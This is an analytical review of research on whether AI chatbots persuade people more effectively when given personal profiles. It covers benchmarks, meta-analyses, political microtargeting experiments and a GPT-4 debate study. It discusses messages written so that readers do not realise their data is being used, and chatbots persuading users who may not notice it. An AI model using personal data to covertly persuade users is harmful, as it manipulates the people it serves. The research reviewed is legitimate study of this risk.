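In *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), ten models used profiles to try to persuade simulated clients in three-round conversations. The model DeepSeek-v3.2 played all the clients, working from written profiles that covered characteristics such as personality and speaking style. The ten models tried to change a client's opinion, help a client in counselling towards a more positive outlook, or talk a client into an everyday favour such as a lift to the airport. DeepSeek-v3.2 also scored each conversation's effect on the client on a nine-point scale.

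The persuading models normally could not see the profiles. When the researchers gave them the full profile and told them to plan around it, the judge scored them 18.24% higher on average for changing opinions. This does not mean that 18% more clients changed their minds.

A chatbot rarely has a complete and correct profile of its user, so the researchers also tested profiles that a model had inferred from the conversation. They did this with two persuading models, whose average scores across the three tasks were as follows:

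| Profile given to the persuading model | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-v3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.05 | 4.47 |
| An irrelevant profile | 3.74 | 4.56 |
| Inferred by DeepSeek-v3.2 | 4.21 | 4.85 |
| Inferred by a small model trained for the task | 4.26 | 5.05 |
| The client's full profile | 4.80 | 5.30 |

Qwen3-8B, the weaker persuader, improved only 21–28% as much with inferred profiles as with the full profile, while DeepSeek-v3.2 improved 46–70% as much. Han and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is inferring the profile from dialogue, and the gap between the last row and the two above it supports this conclusion.

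Some of the improvement may come from something other than knowing the client. The models with full profiles also received an instruction to plan, which could help by itself. When DeepSeek-v3.2 argued about opinions, even an irrelevant profile raised its score from 4.81 to 5.17, about a third of the rise from the full profile.

Simulated users are weak evidence about people, especially on this question. A simulated client's behavior comes largely from the profile in its prompt. If the profile describes the client as results-oriented, the client will tend to respond well to arguments about results, and a persuader given the same profile can choose those arguments. The teacher's reactions do not come from a written description, so any profile of her may omit much of what determines them and include details that are irrelevant to her decision.

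Language models also simulate changes of opinion poorly. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared simulated people with matched human participants and found that the two differed significantly unless the simulation began from realistic opinions. The simulation became less faithful the further its starting opinions were from human ones. In a long conversation, each round starts from the simulated opinion that the previous round produced, so errors can build up.

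*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) lists other known faults in simulated users, including too little variety between them, characters that drift, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. A simulated client that agrees too readily will make any persuader seem more effective than it is. When *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) repeated a simulated experiment with real people, the results were largely different, partly because people often settled for text that was good enough.

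Han and colleagues checked their simulation against people. Five participants wrote profiles of themselves and held 50 conversations with a persuading model, which then talked to simulated versions of them. The average scores were similar, and scores from the paired conversations correlated at between 0.45 and 0.50. But the check did not test whether giving the persuader a real person's profile made it more persuasive, so the 18% improvement was shown only in simulation.

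## What knowing a person can add to a message

A profile makes a system more persuasive only if it leads the system to a message that works better on that person than the one it would send to everyone. Whether such a message exists depends on how differently people respond to the same arguments. This limits the possible gain, and more data about each person may not raise the limit.

### The most that tailoring can gain

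Let t(m, x) be the persuasive effect of message m on a person with attribute x, which could be an age, a motive or a worry. A persuader who knows x can send each person the message that works best on people like them. One who doesn't know x can at best send everyone the message with the largest average effect. If E stands for the average over the whole population, then

tailoring gain = E[max over m of t(m, x)] − max over m of E[t(m, x)]

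The left side is the average effect when the persuader chooses the best message for each person. The right side is the average effect when the persuader sends everyone the single message that works best on average. If the same message is best for everyone, the two sides are equal and the gain is zero, however much the persuader knows.

Take again the city that wants to charge drivers for entering the centre, and suppose half of its residents have young children. The campaign has one argument about cleaner air and another about faster buses, which would raise agreement by these amounts:

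| | Argument A: cleaner air | Argument B: faster buses |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with young children | 12 points | 7 points |
| Other residents | 6 points | 10 points |
| Average | 9 points | 8.5 points |

The best generic message is the one about cleaner air, which moves residents 9 points on average. With perfect tailoring, parents get the cleaner-air argument and everyone else gets the one about buses, which raises the average to 11. The gain is only 2 points because parents, who make up half of the residents, get the same argument either way, while the other half move 4 points further.

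Usually the campaign would have to guess who has children. Suppose it guesses correctly with probability q, both for people with children and for people without, and always acts on the guess. Correct guesses produce 11 points on average and wrong ones 6.5, so the overall average is 6.5 + 4.5q. At 80% accuracy, the average is 10.1 points and the gain falls from 2 points to 1.1. Below about 56% accuracy, the campaign would do better to send everyone the argument about cleaner air.

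A careful persuader would do that, but only if it knew how reliable its guesses were. Software that stores an inferred trait without its confidence score loses this information. Some inferences are also poor enough for the threshold to matter. If people divided evenly into the reserved and the outgoing, the best model in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?*, which had a correlation of 0.05 on that trait, would classify only about 52% of them correctly.

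Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, explain why differences between people don't guarantee a gain from personalization. In their hypothetical example, a shop texts customers either that a sale ends today or that few items are left. Customers spend 26.5 on average after the scarcity message and 24.5 after the deadline message, but those with higher incomes respond better to the deadline. Sending each customer the more effective text raises the average to 26.9. Shchetkina and Berman then change the averages to 31.5 for scarcity and 19.5 for the deadline. Income affects the responses just as much as before, but the scarcity message now does better at practically every income, so tailoring adds nothing. Finding that a message works better on richer or younger people therefore doesn't show that anyone should receive a different one.

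In their statistical model, the gain grows when people vary more in their response to the same message. It usually shrinks when one message is far better on average than the rest, or when the people who respond to one message also respond to the others. Finding people who are easily persuaded by any argument is useful, but their profiles don't help with choosing which argument to use.

Shchetkina and Berman tested the model on two large field experiments that used text messages and other nudges to encourage flu vaccination. Personalization improved on the best single nudge by 4% in the experiment run with Walmart and by 18% in the one run with the Penn and Geisinger health systems. Much of the difference came from the second experiment's more relevant data about each patient, so better information can help. But they calculated that finding nudges that appealed to different people would have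 helped more than an equal increase in how much responses to each nudge varied.

Political messages may benefit less from tailoring. In *What's at stake in political messaging?*, Hewitt (2022) used large online experiments across several elections and policy issues, and found that one message could be many times more effective than another with the same aim. The subgroup differences that theory predicted were unreliable from issue to issue. Where this is true, a campaign gains more by testing its generic messages than by learning about its voters.

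### Why a matched message might work better

One explanation is that people think harder about things that concern them. The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, describes a range of ways to process a message, from weighing the arguments critically (the central end) to relying on emotion or on shortcuts such as how expert the speaker seems (the peripheral end). Harukawa (2021), in work on political microtargeting, explains that where a person falls on this range depends on the message, the person and the social setting together, and a campaign that knows the person can design its advertisement accordingly.

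People tend to weigh arguments more carefully when a message is personally relevant, which helps only a persuader whose arguments are good. A tenant who learns that a proposed rent law covers her own building will read the case for it more closely and be more likely to notice if it is weak.

Matching a message to motives assumes that people do the same thing for different reasons, and that an argument succeeds if it addresses the reason that matters to the person hearing it. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of volunteering. Mentioning networking works better on people who want to build relationships, and mentioning the benefit to society works better on altruists. This account fits the formula most closely because it predicts that the best message will differ from person to person. Relevance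 alone doesn't predict that, since a single topic can be relevant to everybody.

A message may also be more persuasive because of who seems to be sending it. Some anti-smoking campaigns show smokers people of their own age, gender or race. A chatbot can instead adopt a user's vocabulary and refer to her experiences. Teeny told Kellogg Insight that such systems appeal to a strong human desire to be understood, and that some people may come to follow their recommendations without question. Such trust could make any argument more effective, even a generic one. A study might then find that a profile made messages more persuasive even though it had not improved the choice of argument.

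### Why it might backfire

People also know a good deal about how others try to influence them, and they use that knowledge to resist. The marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright named this "persuasion knowledge" in 1994. A shopper who recognizes a sales technique may discount the message that comes with it, and people who recognize tailoring may do the same. However, telling people that a message is tailored may not be enough to cancel its effect. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, ran three studies of political advertisements matched to people's personalities, with and without a pop-up warning. The matched advertisements kept a persuasive advantage despite the warning.

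People may be bothered more by discovering how much the sender knows about them than by the attempt to persuade them. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites a study in which people often failed to notice personalized advertisements inside chatbot replies, but disclosing the advertisements reduced trust and made the advertisements seem more intrusive. People who feel that a message threatens their freedom to choose may respond with anger and negative thoughts, which psychologists call reactance. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a set of meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies), found that both responses were associated with less persuasion, with correlations of −0.23 for anger and −0.18 for negative thoughts. Part of this association may arise because people who already reject a message have more reason to be angry at it.

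A message matched to the wrong motives can be less persuasive than one that isn't matched at all. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, place messages on a continuum from those that support a person's motives, through those unrelated to them, to those that conflict with them. In an experiment with 689 American adults, appeals to volunteer were substantially less successful the more they conflicted with the reader's own reasons for volunteering. In another, with 1,101 adults, appeals to the opposing political side's values reduced persuasion more than appeals to the values of the reader's own side increased it. When a sender isn't sure what somebody cares about, a neutral message may work better.

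*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* found the same asymmetry in donation appeals. Messages personalized for somebody else did consistently worse than generic ones, while correctly personalized messages beat the generic ones in only one of two studies.

Negative effects like these mean that tailoring requires more accurate guesses. Suppose the city's campaign words each argument for its intended audience, so that a wrong guess can send a childless man a message about "your children's lungs", and each wrong guess loses a further 3 points. The campaign must then guess correctly about 73% of the time, up from 56%, for tailoring to beat the generic message.

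### What experiments outside AI have found

Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues combined 702 experiments on matching messages to motives, with 206,482 participants in all. They included studies published up to December 2018, before chatbots could write the messages. On average, matched messages were more persuasive than the messages used for comparison, with a correlation of 0.20, or about 0.4 standard deviations. The average depended on what the matched message was up against and on how the experimenters knew the person's motive:

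| Experiments included | Average effect (r) |
|---|---|
| All experiments on matching to motives | 0.20 |
| Matched message compared with one that conflicts with the person's motives | 0.30 |
| Matched message compared with a generic one | 0.17 |
| Experimenters measured the motive directly | 0.17 |
| Experimenters inferred it, usually from group membership | 0.14 |

The gap between 0.30 and 0.17 suggests that much of the apparent benefit in some studies arose because the comparison message reduced persuasion. Measuring a motive had no statistically significant advantage over inferring it. These studies inferred motives crudely, for example by assuming that Americans hold individualistic values, so the result is weak evidence about what a language model could infer from months of conversation.

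Even an effect of 0.17 is surprisingly large. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, it would be almost 9 points, more than the effect of the best generic chatbot in the earlier hypothetical trial. One likely reason is that the experimenters may not have tested several generic messages and used the strongest for comparison. Nearly two-thirds of the experiments also used students as participants. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found little evidence that unpublished failures had inflated the average, but effects were smaller in health research than in consumer research and fell below 0.10 among patients.

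The results also vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any single case. Most of the likely ranges for a new study's result run from −0.20 or lower to above 0.50. A persuader who matches a message to somebody's motives will usually do better than one who doesn't, but has a real chance of doing worse.

*How persuasive is personalized advertising?* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025), a meta-analysis of 53 experiments, also found that personalized advertisements were generally more effective than generic ones at changing attitudes and intentions to buy. Perceived relevance explained this advantage, but perceived intrusiveness did not. This suggests that feeling watched matters less than critics of personalized advertising might expect, at least for the advertisements in these experiments. People would probably object more to an advertisement that mentioned their divorce than to one that mentioned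 a recent purchase. The result also doesn't show that the personalized advertisements made better arguments, since something as simple as a name can make an advertisement seem relevant.

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring the gain from tailoring, because they compared targeted political advertisements with the best single one. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* reports that they first showed video advertisements about a US immigration bill or universal basic income to more than 23,000 people. Each person saw either one video or only basic information about the policy. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on the responses to predict which videos would work best on which kinds of people. They then recruited more than 5,000 new participants. Some saw the video that had performed best overall, some saw a random one,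 and some saw the one the model predicted would work best on a person like them.

Targeting by one attribute, such as party affiliation, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best video. If the best video moved people by 3 points, for example, targeted videos would move them by about 5. Adding attributes such as age or moral values brought no further benefit. Perhaps one attribute already captured most of the useful differences, or perhaps the model had too few people of each specific type to learn from.

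The advantage also differed substantially between the two policies. On immigration, targeted messages were more than twice as persuasive as the best single message, according to *Political micro-targeting*, a summary of the research by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. In another experiment, the researchers used targeting to choose which issue to raise with each person. They found no evidence that this worked better than showing everyone the same pretested advertisement.

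This evidence applies only partly to chatbots. Tappin and colleagues knew which videos suited which people because they had already measured thousands of responses. A chatbot with a profile but no such measurements has to judge from general knowledge which argument will suit the person, and Hewitt's results suggest that theories about which arguments suit which people are unreliable. A company selling a product is better placed to get such measurements. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that Facebook can see who bought a product and adjust its targeting, while a political campaign seldom learns whether it changed anyone's mind.

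### Demographics, motives and disclosed reasons

*The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, by Teeny and Matz, describes a problem that has always limited tailoring, the identification-customization challenge. A persuader has to find out what matters to each person and then write something suited to it, and generative AI can help with both. Their framework classifies studies by the source and type of information, how complex the personalization is (one trait or several, for instance), and how the message reaches the person. Teeny and Matz think that much research has given persuaders the wrong kind of information. In their view, demographics may be too broad to be much use, while values and preferences should work better. Teeny gives the example of an advertiser who shows a science-fiction fan a commercial for a fantasy film, unaware that this fan can't stand dragons and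 elves.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found that tailoring AI-written messages to ten demographic and political attributes gave them no demonstrable advantage over the best generic message. Teeny and Matz also argued that this result was to be expected with such simple attributes. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, called this argument puzzling because decades of political science show that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes and receptivity to messages. They added that real campaigns can obtain these attributes, unlike psychological ones. But they agreed that richer data might produce an effect, and that the model may not have tailored its messages enough.

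The formula helps resolve part of this dispute. An attribute can predict people's opinions very well and still be useless for tailoring arguments, if the same argument works best on everyone who doesn't already agree. A campaign can use party affiliation to guess a voter's initial opinion. Whether party affiliation also helps the campaign choose an argument depends on the issue, as the contrast between immigration and basic income suggests.

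Teeny and Matz are probably right, on the evidence from outside AI, that motives are a better basis for tailoring messages. Matching a message to motives had an effect of 0.17 compared with using a generic message, while earlier meta-analyses of tailoring to demographics, health beliefs and past behaviour generally report averages of 0.06 to 0.10. The comparison is imperfect because those earlier studies were mostly about health, where matching to motives also works less well. Research on AI is also mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* cites work in which messages matched to personality or values were more persuasive than generic ones, as well as large studies that found little benefit. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no demonstrable advantage for customized messages over a single generic one.

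People who talk to chatbots often give their reasons for a decision, which are more specific than values or personality traits. A smoker may say that he wants to quit before his daughter is old enough to notice, and some stop-smoking programmes already adapt their advice to reasons like his. If motives are more useful for persuasion than demographics, stated reasons and worries should be at least as useful as motives, because they are about the decision itself and the persuader doesn't have to guess them.

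Suppose that among drivers who hesitate to lease an electric car, a third worry about the price, a third about the range and a third about having nowhere to charge it. An argument that answers a driver's own worry makes her 15 points more willing to lease, and either of the other arguments makes her 3 points more willing. A generic message that uses any one of the three arguments therefore raises willingness by 7 points on average, while messages matched to each driver's worry raise it by 15. The gain from matching is 8 points, four times as large as in the example of the city, because each argument has little effect on drivers with a different worry.

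A language model could also write, in seconds, a generic message that covers all three worries. If that message moved everyone by 11 points, half of the gain would disappear. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found that matched messages beat messages that mixed several appeals by about as much as they beat other generic messages (0.17 in both cases), perhaps because the irrelevant parts dilute the relevant one. Their experiments mostly concerned broad motives, though, and a paragraph about price may not weaken the message for someone worried about range.

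Disclosed reasons should add the most to a message when people have different objections to the same choice and no single message answers them all well. They should add less when a few arguments would persuade nearly everyone. A stored reason should also add little if the person would repeat it in the current conversation, because even a chatbot without memory could then respond to it. Much of what people disclose will have no bearing on the choice at hand. A man's fear of losing his job matters a great deal to an argument about a three-year car lease, but probably very little to one about immigration.

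## Experiments with tailored written messages

The simplest tests of tailoring use a single written message instead of a conversation. Researchers ask people about themselves, have a language model write each person a message based on the answers, and compare its effect with that of a message written without the answers. The reader can't reply, so the model has only the information the researchers gave it. These experiments produced conflicting results in 2024, which newer experiments have only partly explained.

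### The dispute of 2024

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported seven experiments with 1,788 participants in total. Most of the messages were advertisements tailored to personality traits such as extraversion and openness to new experience. The researchers gave GPT-3 minimal instructions, such as asking it to sell an iPhone to someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" in one advertisement and to someone "reserved and quiet" in another. Participants marked on a scale which of the two they found more effective, then filled in a personality questionnaire.

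More extraverted people tended to prefer the advertisement for extraverts, and more open people tended to prefer the one for open people. Agreeableness made no difference. Telling participants that an AI had written the advertisements to suit particular personalities did not noticeably weaken their preferences. Across all seven experiments, 30 of the 33 effects went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

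Only the last experiment included generic advertisements, which matter because an extravert who prefers the extraverts' advertisement to the introverts' one might like a generic one just as much. Matz and colleagues invited back earlier participants, whose personalities they already knew, and ChatGPT wrote each of 297 people an advertisement that matched their most pronounced trait. When only the first advertisement each person saw for a weekend in Rome was counted, tailoring raised ratings by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. It also raised the amount people said they would pay by $117, but this estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from a few dollars to almost $230. For Nike sneakers, neither difference was significant, perhaps because a city offers more for different people to like than a shoe does.

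Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) ran four experiments on political advertisements, reported in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*. Participants rated the persuasiveness of ten advertisements on a five-point scale, and the researchers calculated the mismatch between each advertisement's appeal to open people and the participant's own openness. Ratings of real Facebook advertisements fell by 0.07 to 0.08 points for each standard deviation of mismatch. The drop was 0.03 points for advertisements that ChatGPT had rewritten to suit people high or low in openness. For those rewritten by the older GPT-3, it was 0.01 points and just missed statistical significance.

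Simchon and colleagues argued that even small effects matter in close elections. In their simulation, removing a typical mismatch led an extra 2,490 of every 100,000 people to rate the advertisement above the middle of the scale. The researchers counted these people as persuaded, but such a rating does not show that someone would change their vote.

In June 2024, Hackenburg and Margetts published a much larger experiment, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They asked 8,587 Americans about ten attributes, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote each participant outside the control group an argument of about 200 words for a position on one of four issues. The argument drew on the participant's real attributes, on incorrect ones, or on none. The control group read nothing. The researchers told GPT-4 not to mention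 the attributes, so that readers would not realize it was using them.

The table shows how much each kind of message moved opinion, in percentage points, compared with the control group.

| Issue | Incorrect attributes | Correct attributes | No attributes (generic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.03 | 8.02 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 4.21 | 7.29 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 0.96 | 5.62 | 8.37 |
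| Renewable energy | 0.14 | 0.41 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 3.12 | 4.83 | 6.20 |

The average tailoring gain was −1.37 points, which was not statistically different from zero. The reported test implies a 95% interval of roughly −3.6 to 0.9 points, so a large average gain on these issues is unlikely. On China and NATO, tailored messages did significantly worse than generic ones. Almost everyone already supported renewable energy, so no message on that issue had much effect. Giving GPT-4 nine attributes instead of one made no significant difference, and no single attribute was more useful than the others.

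Hackenburg and Margetts suggested three explanations. The most persuasive argument for a policy may depend little on who reads it. GPT-4 may also have represented the beliefs of particular groups inaccurately. Or it may have represented the typical opinion of a group such as Democrats accurately but not the range of opinion within it, and so produced stereotyped messages that put people off.

Teeny and Matz replied in a letter to the journal, warning against treating the result as conclusive. They objected to the simple attributes and argued that the model had not personalized the messages enough. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that it had not. Their data showed that readers of tailored messages were only about 4 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to think the message would appeal most to someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. They defended their choice of attributes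 and noted that, unlike several of the studies the letter cited, they had measured changes in attitude in a large sample. They also denied having concluded that personalization doesn't work. Their paper had called the result a likely "lower bound" on what language models could achieve by microtargeting, since better models or other methods might succeed where theirs had failed.

The lower bound is a reasonable guess about the future, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Tailoring did harm on two of the four issues. A better model may also write better generic messages, so it may not gain more from tailoring.

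A later experiment is relevant to the complaint that GPT-4 had personalized too little. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, GPT-4 argued against the existing views of about 3,700 Americans, on immigration in one study and school teaching in the other. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one that drew on their personal traits and beliefs. Both kinds of message had an effect of a few percentage points, and neither was clearly better, although the studies were large enough to detect a difference of about 2 points. The tailored messages differed from the generic ones in presentation, but when a model summarized each message's main argument in a sentence, the summaries largely overlapped, which suggests that GPT-4 mostly gave different people the same argument in different words. If tailoring helps mainly by finding the argument that suits a person, these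 messages had little chance to benefit from it.

### Donations, advertisements and replies to abuse

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* tested tailored charity appeals by letting participants donate real money. In two studies with 658 and 642 Americans, each participant read six short posts from cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. Tailored posts suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity. Wrongly tailored posts suited roughly the opposite person. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might read an appeal written for a young, left-leaning woman with no religion.

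In the first study, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for wrongly tailored ones. The gain was statistically significant but was about a quarter of a cent per post. Wrong tailoring hardly affected donations this time, although the AI's wrongly tailored posts still received lower ratings than its generic ones.

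The paper suggests that tailoring worked in the second study because the human writers were addressing people like themselves. That can't explain any improvement in the AI's posts, which were the same in both studies, and the benefit of tailoring did not differ significantly between human and AI posts. Chance is at least as likely an explanation. The posts were also limited to 280 characters, which left little room to change more than the tone.

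*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) tested tailored messages in advertising campaigns on Meta's platforms. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote the text and adapted it to four demographic groups by changing its tone, adding themes relevant to the group or emphasizing different parts of the source material. On average, the tailored advertisements did not get significantly more engagement than untailored ones, and some strategies reduced engagement in some groups. Survey ratings of the advertisements' appeal did not always match how users behaved on the platforms.

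Tailored wording also led Meta's software to shift delivery towards the intended audience by up to 8%, without any instruction about whom to target. This could be useful to an advertiser even if the text persuades nobody. It also complicates the comparison, because tailored and untailored advertisements may have reached somewhat different people. People can also click on an advertisement without buying anything, so engagement does not establish persuasion.

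*LLM-Generated Ads*, from late 2025, tested personality-tailored advertisements, but its results are harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 wrote one-line phone advertisements for people high in openness or neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), and 400 people each rated one of these or a human-written equivalent. Open people rated the model's advertisement for openness at 4.14 out of 5, while other people rated it at 3.71. This difference may not be due to the wording, because open people may be keener on new phones and the study had no generic advertisement for comparison. People high in neuroticism rated the model's advertisement for them slightly lower than everyone else did, though the difference was not significant. An advertisement that appeals to people's worries may remind them of reasons not to buy the phone.

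Most of these experiments relied on questionnaires. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) instead used text that people had written earlier for other purposes, which is closer to a chat history. Counterspeech is a reply that challenges an abusive comment. Llama 2, an openly available model, wrote replies to 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit. For the generic replies, the model was given only the comment. For the others, it was also given the preceding messages in the thread, the commenter's earlier posts, or both. Almost 4,800 people then judged a selection of the replies.

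One group of judges saw only the comments and replies. They thought replies based on both the thread and ten of the commenter's earlier posts were more likely to persuade the commenter than generic replies were. The replies that used earlier posts were also about a third longer on average, which may have helped. A second group also saw the thread and a summary of the commenter's writing. In their judgment, only replies based on the thread alone were significantly more likely to persuade the commenter than generic ones. The evidence that the earlier posts helped is therefore weak.

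Several other versions did much worse than the generic one, but personal information was probably not the cause. Those versions came from models that the researchers had trained further on example replies or Reddit conversations. One of them received the same thread and earlier posts as the successful version, but only 9% of its replies appealed to the commenter to behave differently, compared with all of the successful version's replies.

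None of the judges had written the abusive comments, so their answers are predictions about other people. Cima and colleagues cite a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which replies adapted to hateful posts increased toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posting.

### Why the results differ

Studies that compared tailored messages with generic ones have not consistently found that the tailored messages work better. In May 2026, Kellogg Insight said that individualized messages performing better was the common theme of research on AI and personalized persuasion, but that is true only if one counts studies that never made this comparison.

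In the NATO result, messages based on correct attributes beat messages based on incorrect ones by almost 5 points, but a generic message did better than both. An experiment without the generic message would have reported a large benefit from matching. Most of the experiments by Matz and colleagues compared better matches with worse ones in this way, as did Simchon and colleagues' test of AI-written advertisements. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that their results could come partly from mismatched messages being less persuasive. Studies that include both generic and wrong-profile messages can separate the benefit of a correct guess about someone from the loss of persuasiveness that usually follows a wrong one.

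The generic messages also varied in quality. For the trip to Rome, Matz and colleagues asked ChatGPT to "Write a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome". The generic example they print is also shorter than the three tailored ones beside it. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 that it was a political persuasion expert and should choose its arguments, tone and style to be as persuasive as possible. They called the result the "best message", though they had not chosen it by testing several. A tailored message is much more likely to beat a generic message written from the first prompt than one written from the second.

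Results also depend on whether researchers ask people to rate a message or measure its effect on them. In one experiment by Matz and colleagues, each participant saw only one iPhone advertisement and one political speech. Participants rated matched messages as more effective, but these messages did not make them significantly more willing to pay for the phone or donate to the politician. Simchon and colleagues defended the use of ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived persuasiveness and attitudes or intentions. With a correlation of that size, a message can still receive higher ratings without changing people's minds. Conversely, tailored posts in the second donation study raised more money even though readers did not find them significantly more persuasive.

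The kind of attribute may also matter, as Teeny and Matz argued, but these experiments can't settle the question. The studies of personality mostly measured ratings, often without a generic message for comparison, while the two large political studies measured attitudes and relied mainly on demographic and political information. None of them tailored the same argument to personality for some people and to demographics for others. Tailoring to demographic attributes did help in one of the donation studies, which is evidence against the idea that tailoring works for personality but not for demographics.

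Among the tests that compared tailored messages with generic ones and measured an outcome beyond ratings, only the Rome trip test and the second donation study showed a clear gain. The political experiments, the sneaker test, the first donation study and the Meta campaigns did not. Models from 2025 or earlier wrote all the tailored text, and the newest systems may choose arguments better. Even so, these results give little support to the claim that a few facts about a reader reliably make a written message more persuasive.

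### What a written message leaves out

A model that writes a single message cannot correct a wrong assumption about the reader. For example, it might address noise when a tenant opposes a new housing development because she is worried about her rent. In a conversation, the tenant could mention her rent, either unprompted or when the chatbot asks about her concerns. Hackenburg and Margetts called for research on personalization in dialogue, where they thought its advantages might be larger than in static messages.

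The advantage could also be smaller, because even a chatbot without a profile can respond to what the tenant says about her rent, but written experiments can't show whether it is smaller.

These experiments also can't show how people respond to a persuader that has been helping them with something else. Participants read the messages as advertisements, appeals or political arguments, usually from a sender they had no history with. Someone who has spent an hour going over her tenancy agreement with a chatbot might trust its opinion of a new housing development more than a leaflet. Or she might not notice that it was trying to persuade her, as can happen with sponsored recommendations in a chatbot's answers.

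## Experiments with tailored live conversation

A personal profile could be more or less useful for persuasion in a live conversation than in a written message. To measure its effect in conversation, researchers have given a model personal facts about some of the people it talks to but not others.

### Debates with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments, reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). They held 600 short online debates with 900 people, each of whom faced either another participant or GPT-4 on one of 30 questions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts that the participant had just given in a survey: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. They instructed GPT-4 to use these facts to find more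 persuasive arguments.

Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, and lasted about ten minutes. Software assigned participants to a side at random, which meant many argued for something they did not believe. All participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before learning their side and again after the debate. Salvi and colleagues counted movement towards the opponent's side as persuasion.

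GPT-4 with the six facts had 81.2% higher odds than a human opponent of winning greater agreement (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this result doesn't mean that GPT-4 was 81% more persuasive. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people who debate a human finish with a score of 4 or 5 for the opponent's side. The odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.812 gives 1.21, which corresponds to about 55 people out of 100. That is 15 more people, an increase of a little over a third.

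Salvi and colleagues also report that when tailored GPT-4 and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time (odds of 1.812 to 1, or 1.812 ÷ 2.812). This percentage doesn't measure how far anyone's opinion moved. In a simpler analysis, tailored GPT-4 shifted opinions 0.36 points further than a human did on the five-point scale.

Neither figure is a tailoring gain, because both compare GPT-4 with people. The full results, relative to a human opponent without the facts, were as follows:

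| Opponent | Difference in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with the six facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without the facts | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with the six facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

Only the bottom row clearly differs from zero. Testing whether the six facts made the difference requires comparing the two versions of GPT-4 directly, because one result can be statistically significant and another not, even when the gap between them could easily be chance. In that comparison, tailored GPT-4 had 48.7% higher odds than untailored GPT-4, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and P = 0.07. The article originally reported P = 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, because of a calculation error that Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected in *Author Correction* in September.

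The study therefore neither establishes nor rules out a gain from tailoring. If the same conversion applies, tailored GPT-4 would beat untailored GPT-4 in about 60% of unequal comparisons, with an interval from 49% to 69%. The top of that range would be a substantial advantage, but with about 150 debates for each version, the experiment was too small to distinguish such an advantage from none. The corrected article now advises caution about crediting personalization. Anything written about the study before September 2026 may repeat the older, stronger claim.

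The human opponents were also easy to outperform. In every kind of debate except those with tailored GPT-4, participants tended to end up more firmly on the side they had argued for. Tailored GPT-4 may have looked strong partly because ordinary debating moved people away from their opponent's position.

### The largest experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues had a much larger sample, with 76,977 British adults in three experiments. They used 19 models to argue for 707 political positions.

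The researchers tried three ways of tailoring. The simplest, described earlier, added participants' starting opinions and written reasons to the prompt. The second was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples. These examples included that information and nine demographic and political details. The third used a separate model, called a reward model, to score possible replies. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and the reward model used the same personal information to pick the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

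Across all methods and experiments, tailoring added 0.43 points on the 100-point scale (interval 0.22 to 0.64), only about 5% of the 8.5-point effect of an untailored conversation. Because the interval excludes zero, this is better evidence than the debates provide that tailoring increases persuasion. No single method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

Other changes to the chatbot mattered more:

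| Change | Additional effect in points |
|---|---|
| Tailoring, all methods combined | 0.43 |
| A model trained with ten times as much computation | 1.59 |
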